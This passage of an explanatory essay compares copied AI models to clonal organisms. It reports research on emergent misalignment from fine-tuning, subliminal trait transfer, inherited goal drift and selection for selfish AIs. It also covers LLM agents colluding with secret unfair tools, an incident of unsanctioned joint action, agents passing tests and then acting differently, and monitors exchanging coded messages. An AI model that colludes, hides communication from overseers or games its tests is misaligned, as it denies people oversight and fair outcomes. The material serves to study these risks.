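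An error that went undetected would also be unlikely to produce a cheater. Changing one DNA letter can disable an amoeba's gene, but changing one of a model's trillion weights usually has little effect. Flipping the wrong bit could make a weight enormous, though that seems more likely to garble the model's output than to make the model exploit other copies.

### Faults in the processor

A checksum can detect changes to a stored file, but not errors in the calculations that produced it. Processors sometimes miscalculate without warning. Meta (2025) estimates about one such fault per thousand devices, and some devices start to fail only after months of use. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that these errors can get past the hardware's error-correcting codes.

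Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent faults. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, with the order of operations fixed so that only a fault could make the results differ. Healthy machines always produced identical results. Models trained on faulty machines drifted to different weights, even though their training error stayed about the same. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the faulty machines, most performed normally, but on some machines the error spiked, and in a few cases this ruined the weights.

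Such faults do occur in large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta could count only the faults that somebody noticed. In *TrainSDC* (2026), a purpose-built detector caught 71 per cent of the faults that researchers injected into the training of one small model and 63 per cent in another. It caught only about 42 per cent of the smallest faults.

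A fault during the original training changes the weights before they are copied, so every copy inherits the same change and no differences arise between them. A fault in a running instance may spoil an answer, but it does not change the stored weights. A fault could produce something like a new mutant only if it occurred while somebody was retraining one copy separately.

### Could error correction keep an AI's goals fixed?

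In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that digital storage could make goals extremely stable. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. An institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, could keep an exact copy of the system that began it. If later versions seemed to be changing, the institution could restart the original and have it judge them. They conclude that such an arrangement could last unless a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate interference ended it.

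The storage part of this argument is strong. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance of being lost in a given year, and replaces lost copies annually. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10^-20, or about one in 100 billion over a billion years. Independence is the weak point. Bairavasundaram and colleagues found that corruption on different disks in the same system tended to occur together, so the copies would need separate sites and different hardware.

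Keeping an AI's behaviour stable is harder than keeping its file stable. If an AI's goals sat in a separate file that learning never changed, preserving that file would be enough. In a language model, whatever functions as goals is spread through the weights, and further training changes them. An AI that never learned would avoid this problem, but it would have to apply its old goals without knowing how the world had changed. A restarted original could help supervise its successors if it understood their situation well enough to tell harmful changes from useful ones.

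### How variation returns

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that the differences are inherited, and that they affect how many copies each individual leaves. The table covers the first two requirements for the main ways AI copies come to differ.

| Source of difference | What changes | Do further copies inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller set of examples) | The weights | Yes, if someone copies the tuned file |
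| Training on another model's output | The weights of the model being trained | Yes, and the trait has passed between lineages |
| Stored memory | Notes or records kept between sessions | Only if the memory goes with the copy |
| Instructions | The text that sets the task | Only if an operator or another agent reuses them |
| Long context | The conversation or work record so far | Not usually, unless a successor receives the record |
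| Self-modification | Weights, code, memory or instructions | Yes, if the system saves the change and copies include it |

Exact copying removes accidental mutations, but it also passes on deliberate changes almost perfectly. If someone fine-tunes a model and copies the result a million times, every copy has the altered weights, and the copies' checksums all match.

Self-modification is the least tested of the six. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) is a theoretical paper on how a system could rewrite its own software in ways its earlier versions had not foreseen and still preserve certain critical features. A checksum would not help here, because it can show that a file has changed but not whether the change was an improvement.

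### A narrow change with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning can change much more than the developer meant to change. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security weakness. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and extends it.

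The effect depends on what the training examples seem to teach. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. Wang and colleagues found it after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not after training on good advice about the same subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

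Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

Emergent misalignment is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. In most cases, misalignment grew as the model learned its narrow training data better. They tried several training schedules, but none taught the narrow task without also causing broad misalignment.

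A developer could cause this kind of change by accident. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated answers caused some. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

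This resembles pleiotropy. Because the change is broad, a bad variant is more dangerous but also easier to find, since testers can notice the problem in areas far from the original training. The change was also easy to reverse in these experiments. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples.

Tests of emergent misalignment show that a small inherited change can alter behaviour well outside the area where someone introduced it. Emergent misalignment isn't cheating in itself, since the tests measured harmful answers to people, not whether an instance exploited other instances or did less than its share.

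### Traits passed through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text another model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that are never mentioned in the text, provided the two models share the same base model. They called the effect subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", which began as the same model, on 10,000 of the lists. Then they asked the student about its favourite animal.

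The proportion of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent when the test used the same opening instruction as training, which identified the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. The proportion was 12.9 per cent with no opening instruction and 19.9 per cent with one that identified the model as ChatGPT.

The effect also depended on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, a common method that needs less computation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. The effect was strongest when that set was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Some preferences, such as one for dolphins, never transferred, and no preferences transferred in tests on Llama 3.1.

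Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA. That explanation fits the open models they studied well, but it is less certain for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

Even a fragile effect matters for inheritance because it can carry a trait into a model that is not a copy of the one where the trait began, much as a plasmid carries genes between bacteria. A filter that looks for suspicious words would miss a trait transmitted through a list of numbers.

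### Drift that a successor inherits

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can also depart from its instructions with no change to its weights. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this "goal drift" with a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

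The drift score compares an agent's investments with and without pressure. If an agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. With simple instructions, the four models scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

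In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps of a similar simulation. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, to continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they started afresh, drifted further from it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it. In a harder test, where the agent had to drop a temporary goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

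A model's own record can have the same effect. When the researchers changed the goal halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering mostly switched to the new one.

The successor thus inherits the drift through the record, even though its weights are unchanged. Menon and colleagues tested one handover at a time, so it is unclear how long the drift lasts. If each handover preserved 90 per cent of it, about 35 per cent would remain after ten. Starting a new instance without the old record would remove the drift all at once. The results also varied considerably between the simulated fund and a simulated emergency room, so they may not apply to other work.

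### Would selection favour selfish copies?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all the conditions for natural selection, which don't require DNA or even exact copying. The systems will differ because users need different things. They will resemble earlier systems because developers copy, modify or imitate those. Some will spread more than others because they work or sell better.

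Suppose a firm runs two versions of an agent and adjusts the number of instances of each every week. If the ratio of one version to the other grows by 10 per cent each week, that version will go from 1 per cent of the instances to half in about 48 weeks. If the two versions are exact copies, nothing evolves, however many instances the firm runs. Hendrycks emphasises that AI generations could pass in minutes, but that speed affects evolution only if the generations differ.

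He expects selection to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, intentionally or not. An agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law". If the second agent earns more, competing firms will copy it. An AI that merely appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful.

People choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and this selection can favour obedience. Developers can also test a version before releasing it, retrain it or withdraw it, whereas an amoeba that cheats gets more spores without anyone selecting it.

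Hendrycks argues that competition limits this choice, because a careful firm may lose business to a less careful one. This is plausible where misconduct is profitable and customers can't see it. But his argument is about incentives, and the experiments on fine-tuning and drift did not measure whether the altered systems would be copied more often. For now, people control most copying, so the breeding comparison seems closer. That comparison would be much less reassuring if AI systems decided which versions to copy.

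His argument is also more about selfishness towards humans than cheating between copies. He expects kin selection to make AIs favour each other over people, because they have more in common with each other. Whether near-identical copies would cooperate is a separate question.

### The same flaw in every copy

Exact copying also creates a risk that all the models will fail at once, because they share any flaw in the original. Suppose that each independently trained model has a 1 per cent chance of some dangerous flaw. Among 1,000 such models, about ten would have it, and the other 990 could continue working. If all 1,000 are copies of one model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average number of flawed models is ten in both cases.

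Hendrycks makes a similar point using the example of farmers who plant several crop varieties so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. He uses the example to explain why AI systems will probably be varied, but it also illustrates the danger if they are not.

Uniformity also makes some safeguards useless. If one of three stored copies of a file is damaged, comparing them reveals which one, but comparing the answers of three identical models doesn't reveal a flaw they share. If three independent reviewers each miss a fault 10 per cent of the time, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases, whereas three copies with the same blind spot would all miss it once in ten.

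This drawback is smaller for groups that start from a single cell. An amoeba group founded by a non-fruiting mutant fails, but thousands of other groups have different founders. Releasing a model also starts a population from a single founder, the file of weights. If that file is flawed and most of the world's users rely on its copies, few unaffected groups remain to replace them.

However, a flaw in AI copies is easier to repair than a mutation in a body. A company can replace a faulty file on all its own computers within hours, whereas a doctor can't correct a mutation in every cell. But the company first has to discover the flaw, and it can't replace copies that other people have downloaded.

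## AI copies that diverge: would they need policing?

The analogy between AI copies and clones is weakest when it comes to shared goals. Ants in a clone have a common evolutionary interest, because a gene variant spreads equally well whichever identical sister reproduces. Copies of an AI model share dispositions, so they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, but they can still have different goals. If two copies are each told to "finish my task" and only one computer is free, their goals conflict because "my" refers to a different user in each case.

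### One model, two employers

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example of this conflict. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting climate change at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Suppose copies of the same model manage both funds, and neither fund values cleaning the other town's streets.

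| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 gives to its own town |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 gives to climate | 40,000 units each | Fund 1: 20,000; Fund 2: 50,000 |
| Fund 1 gives to its own town | Fund 1: 50,000; Fund 2: 20,000 | 30,000 units each |

Each fund gets 10,000 units more by giving to its own town, whatever the other fund does. But if both do this, each gets 30,000 units instead of the 40,000 it would have got if both had given to the climate. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A clonal ant in the same position would give to the climate, because her sister's gain would count as much as her own.

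Cooperation between copies can also be harmful. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people want firms' pricing algorithms to compete, so cooperation between those algorithms would be collusion. A measure that stops copies from cheating each other could therefore make it easier for them to cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve.

### Would copies form a superorganism?

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) takes the most optimistic view of cooperation between copies. Emulations are hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion to further the group's aims. Such a group could save a rested, alert emulation, run a fresh copy for each short task, and then delete the copy. Shulman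 thinks this might multiply productivity several times over. If wages barely covered the price of computing, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid emulations that refused deletion.

In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to other intelligent programs and compared the result to social insects.

This explains why copies with shared aims might win, but not why copies would share aims in the first place. Shulman's answer is mostly to select the right originals to copy. Some people might regard being deleted and replaced with a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others would die for a cause if another copy could carry on their work. He adds that an original who cared equally about two future copies would want them to care equally about each other, and would try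 to shape them that way.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, in effect predicting that copies would need some policing. He argues that copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and that what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. Returning to a single version would keep their values aligned but lose much of that learning. Detecting and removing differences in values could also take a lot of resources, and even perfectly matched values don't guarantee well-coordinated action. He expects property rights, contracts and trade to achieve most of the same gains. Emulations would need property rights anyway as protection against unrelated emulations, so applying them among copies would take few extra resources.

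Hendrycks comes closer to Shulman when he predicts that kin selection will make AI systems loyal to each other. (He states Hamilton's rule with the inequality reversed, but correctly concludes that low relatedness works against altruism.) But overall similarity isn't enough here either. A loyal disposition would spread through kin selection only if the systems receiving help also carried it and the help led to more copies of them than of less loyal rivals.

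Hendrycks also gives reasons to expect conflict. An AI that delegates a goal has to divide it into parts, and the parts can clash. He compares this to the US government, where one agency once campaigned to make Americans eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. Copies working for one employer could get in each other's way for the same reason.

### Nearly shared aims can still end badly

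Conitzer and Oesterheld use an example that bears on how much conflict it takes to do serious harm. Two agents each provide part of a service, and each chooses that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The whole service is only as good as its worse part. Both agents care about the overall quality, but the one that chooses the lower quality gets a bonus of 4. If they choose the same quality, each gets a bonus of 2.

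If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, while its partner's payoff falls to 6. The partner can then get 8 by matching it, or 9 by dropping to 5. At every level above 0, an agent gets one unit more by going one step below its partner than by matching it, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Each agent then gets 2, and the people who wanted a good service get the worst possible one. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small compared with what is at stake, but doesn't change the outcome.

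Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms, which use only the learner's own payoff, would reach this equilibrium. So training two agents to be almost perfectly aligned with people does not ensure they will work well together.

The agents in this example don't have to be copies. If they were copies that always made the same choice, neither could undercut the other, and the best choice for both would be 7. Whether copies can avoid undercutting each other therefore depends on whether they treat their choices as linked.

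### When one copy's choice is evidence about another's

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI should consider what its own choice indicates about its copy's choice. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and one fund manager's choice doesn't cause its copy's. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should also consider what its choice indicates, so a manager should take into account that if it chooses the climate, its copy probably will too.

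Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn the second view into a measure of stability. A shared strategy is stable if no agent expects to gain by switching, given that each of the others would make the same switch with probability s. In the example of the funds, a manager that switches from its own town to the climate gives up 10,000 units for its own fund. With probability s, the other manager switches too, which brings the first fund 20,000. The switch pays if

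20,000s > 10,000

or whenever s is above one half. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness.

The resemblance is only formal, however. A worker ant gains by helping because her sister's offspring carry her genes, while the fund manager gains because its copy will probably help in return, and it need not care about the other fund. If the manager could see that its copy had already given to the climate, its own choice would no longer be evidence of what the copy will do, and it would do better to give to its own town, whereas the ant would still help if her sister had already done so.

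Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies that reason this way always settle on the best strategy they can share. But exact copies would need the same model, numerical precision, supporting software and instructions, which is rare in practice. For less similar agents, each agent's loss compared with the best shared strategy is at most

R(1 − s^(n − 1))

where R is the difference between an agent's best and worst possible payoffs and n is the number of agents. If s is 0.95, the loss can't exceed 5 per cent of R for two agents, but for 20 agents the limit is 62 per cent. Actual losses may be much smaller, but high similarity guarantees little in a large group.

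People could also design the programs that act for them to cooperate with similar agents. The simplest such program, which Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss, cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself, so even a harmless update to one program would end the cooperation.

Oesterheld and others propose a more forgiving version in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Each program receives only a number that measures how different the two programs are, and cooperates if that number is below a threshold. In their example, the measured difference is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. Each program scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

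If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one owner tries to cheat by lowering their program's threshold to 0.9, that program cooperates 80 per cent of the time. But it also looks different from its partner, so the partner cooperates only 90 per cent of the time. The cheat's average payoff is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2, or 2.9, down from 3.

Cooperation based on measured similarity works much like recognition between slime-mould clones, and presumably has the same weakness. Like a mutant amoeba that still displays the right signal, an AI copy could get away with cheating if the measurement missed how it differed from the others. Learning to cooperate this way is also hard. Programs that started from random settings and learned to do the best for themselves generally ended up defecting, while those first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation.

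### Do current models cooperate with similar partners?

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar its partner was, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and recorded ten decisions at each step. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. The other three behaved differently:

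- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70 per cent of the time, when the reported similarity was 80 per cent, but at higher levels its cooperation fell back to zero.
- GPT-4o chose almost at random throughout, with a slow rise in cooperation.

With only ten decisions at each step, the true rate could be as low as about 74 per cent even where the score was perfect. But the difference between the results at 0 and 100 per cent similarity is much too large to be chance.

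The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. Maximising their own payoff was an important consideration in every scenario, while concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. As reported similarity rose, more of the reasoning treated the two decisions as linked. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that cooperation depended on whether models expected their partner to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the partner was the same model. That finding supports the distinction between shared dispositions and a shared identity or aim.

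Such cooperation could be easy to exploit. Some models cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on random noise. A cheater might therefore only need to appear similar, much as an anarchistic honeybee's eggs escape removal because they resemble the queen's. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players.

### What happened in groups

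In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) show how agents that run the same model can end up policing each other. They had 12 such agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units and was told to finish with as many as possible. In each round the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. No pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation.

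After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and then the game began again. This continued for ten generations. The agents' weights never changed, so only their written strategies could evolve.

Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also give up some of their own resources to punish others, only the Claude groups used this to raise their scores. Their strategies for penalising free-riders grew more elaborate over the generations, while the GPT-4o agents became less trusting. Results also differed between runs of the same model, depending partly on the first strategies.

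All three models are now old, and their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that policing can be useful to agents with identical weights when each pursues its own score, and that they don't always establish it.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used newer models and much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and turn them into computer code. Some instructions asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "prosocial", and others for a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". The programs then played the games, so the models did not make decisions during play.

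Copies of one model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions. In a public goods game, Claude's collective strategies contributed in 68 per cent of the situations tested and its selfish ones in 8 per cent. The figures were 67 and 9 per cent for GPT and 39 and 14 per cent for Gemini.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to adopt the model and attitude of others with higher payoffs. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Efficiency runs from 0 per cent for the lowest possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the highest.

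| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions prevailed in all three games when groups were large. Collective instructions fared somewhat better in small groups. The simulation's random changes of attitude would have left about half the users with collective instructions if payoffs had made no difference. Even in groups of four, the share fell below that level in two of the three games, which means selection worked against the collective attitude.

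The population included strategies from three different models, so this was not a test of pure copies. Groups that used only one model's strategies also did worse as the selfish share grew, though Gemini's still did well in the public goods game when all its strategies were selfish.

### Cooperation against others

Agents may also cooperate too readily. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered one player in a four-player game a secret advantage to share with a partner of its choice. The advantage was either a private communication channel or a strategic hint. The offer explicitly described the advantage as unfair to the other players, and both partners could refuse.

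Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused when the description mentioned the unfairness. When a neutral description left it out, Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hint 90 per cent, while Claude accepted the channel 100 per cent of the time and the hint 49 per cent. Warnings about ethics reduced acceptance to between 0 and 16 per cent in the larger models.

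The alliances also helped their members. In a bluffing card game between smaller models, players with a secret channel challenged others' claims 31 per cent of the time instead of 98 per cent, mainly because they had agreed not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game.

The potential partners in the acceptance tests were different models, so the results don't show whether copies collude more readily than different models do. Kundu's results suggest that copies might, if they expect each other to make the same choice. Collusion also occurs outside games. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many but not all of the agents in one incident joined an unsanctioned joint action.

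### Restarting from a checked version

Each of the main biological restraints has a possible counterpart for AI copies. Shulman's comparison was with social insects. The more specific parallels below are inferences, not findings from the AI papers.

Regularly replacing AI copies with fresh copies of a tested version is the closest parallel to starting a group from one cell. Shulman proposes this for emulations, whose values might otherwise change with experience. Suppose that each day 1 per cent of the copies that still have their original values lose them. After 100 days without restarts, 63 per cent would have changed. With daily restarts, no more than about 1 per cent would have changed at any time.

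But restarting a copy restores only its dispositions. Two fresh copies working for different users have conflicting aims as soon as they receive their instructions, whereas cells descended from one founder share a common interest from the start.

Shared records could also undo the benefit, as fusion between young colonies did in the bread-mould experiment, because fresh copies that read notes from their altered predecessors could inherit those changes.

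The test may also miss a fault. Hendrycks warns that a capable agent might recognise a test, behave well until it ends, and act differently after release. Each restart would then restore the fault.

### Tying usefulness to cooperation

The counterpart of pleiotropy would be a model that couldn't become selfish without becoming less capable. Willis's experiment suggests this link is weak in current models, because the same model could write working strategies for either attitude on request.

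A link can also restrain fair behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both Zeng and Rudzicz's unfair tools and similar tools that were openly available to every player, whereas Qwen2.5-72B refused the unfair tools and always accepted the fair ones. If caution makes a model less useful, its users have a reason to train the caution out or choose another model. Developers can deliberately look for a change that breaks such a link, whereas mutation can break it only by chance.

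### Keeping copies apart

Small, separate groups of AI agents could protect cooperators much as population viscosity can. If half of all users choose collective instructions and groups form at random, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective. For groups of 64, the chance is about one in 2 × 10^19. Small groups therefore give cooperators more chances to benefit from each other without a free-rider present, and this is how Willis and colleagues explain why smaller groups had better results.

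Separation can also make collusion harder. Shulman suggests allowing monitors to send only short, public messages, so that they can't exchange coded ones. But copies don't need to communicate to act alike. The models in Kundu's experiment exchanged no messages, and most cooperated because they expected a similar partner to do the same. Separated copies could likewise make the same harmful decision because each expects the others to make it.

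### Monitoring by copies or by others

Having copies monitor each other is the most direct counterpart of worker policing. If the copies have a common aim, monitoring can still help by correcting errors, as it seems to in clonal ants. If they work for different users, each also has a reason to stop the others from taking more than their share. But a copy is a poor judge of flaws it shares, and it may have no reason to report an action that benefits all the copies at people's expense.

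Honeybee workers police each other partly because most have different fathers, so their interests diverge. Shulman's proposal for enforcing treaties between rival states similarly relies on inspectors with different interests. Each side would supply AI copies from its own lineage to a joint inspection team, and any member could raise the alarm on its own.

Zeng and Rudzicz's results give some support for mixing models. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a secret hint, but chose Claude as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Claude refused, so only 3 per cent of the offers led to an alliance. However, refusing to join does not mean Claude would report the attempt, and the neutral wording showed that it could easily stop refusing.

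The benefit of mixed monitoring depends on how independent the monitors are. Models from different companies would probably share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, but they wouldn't be fully independent. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different developers make remarkably similar errors.
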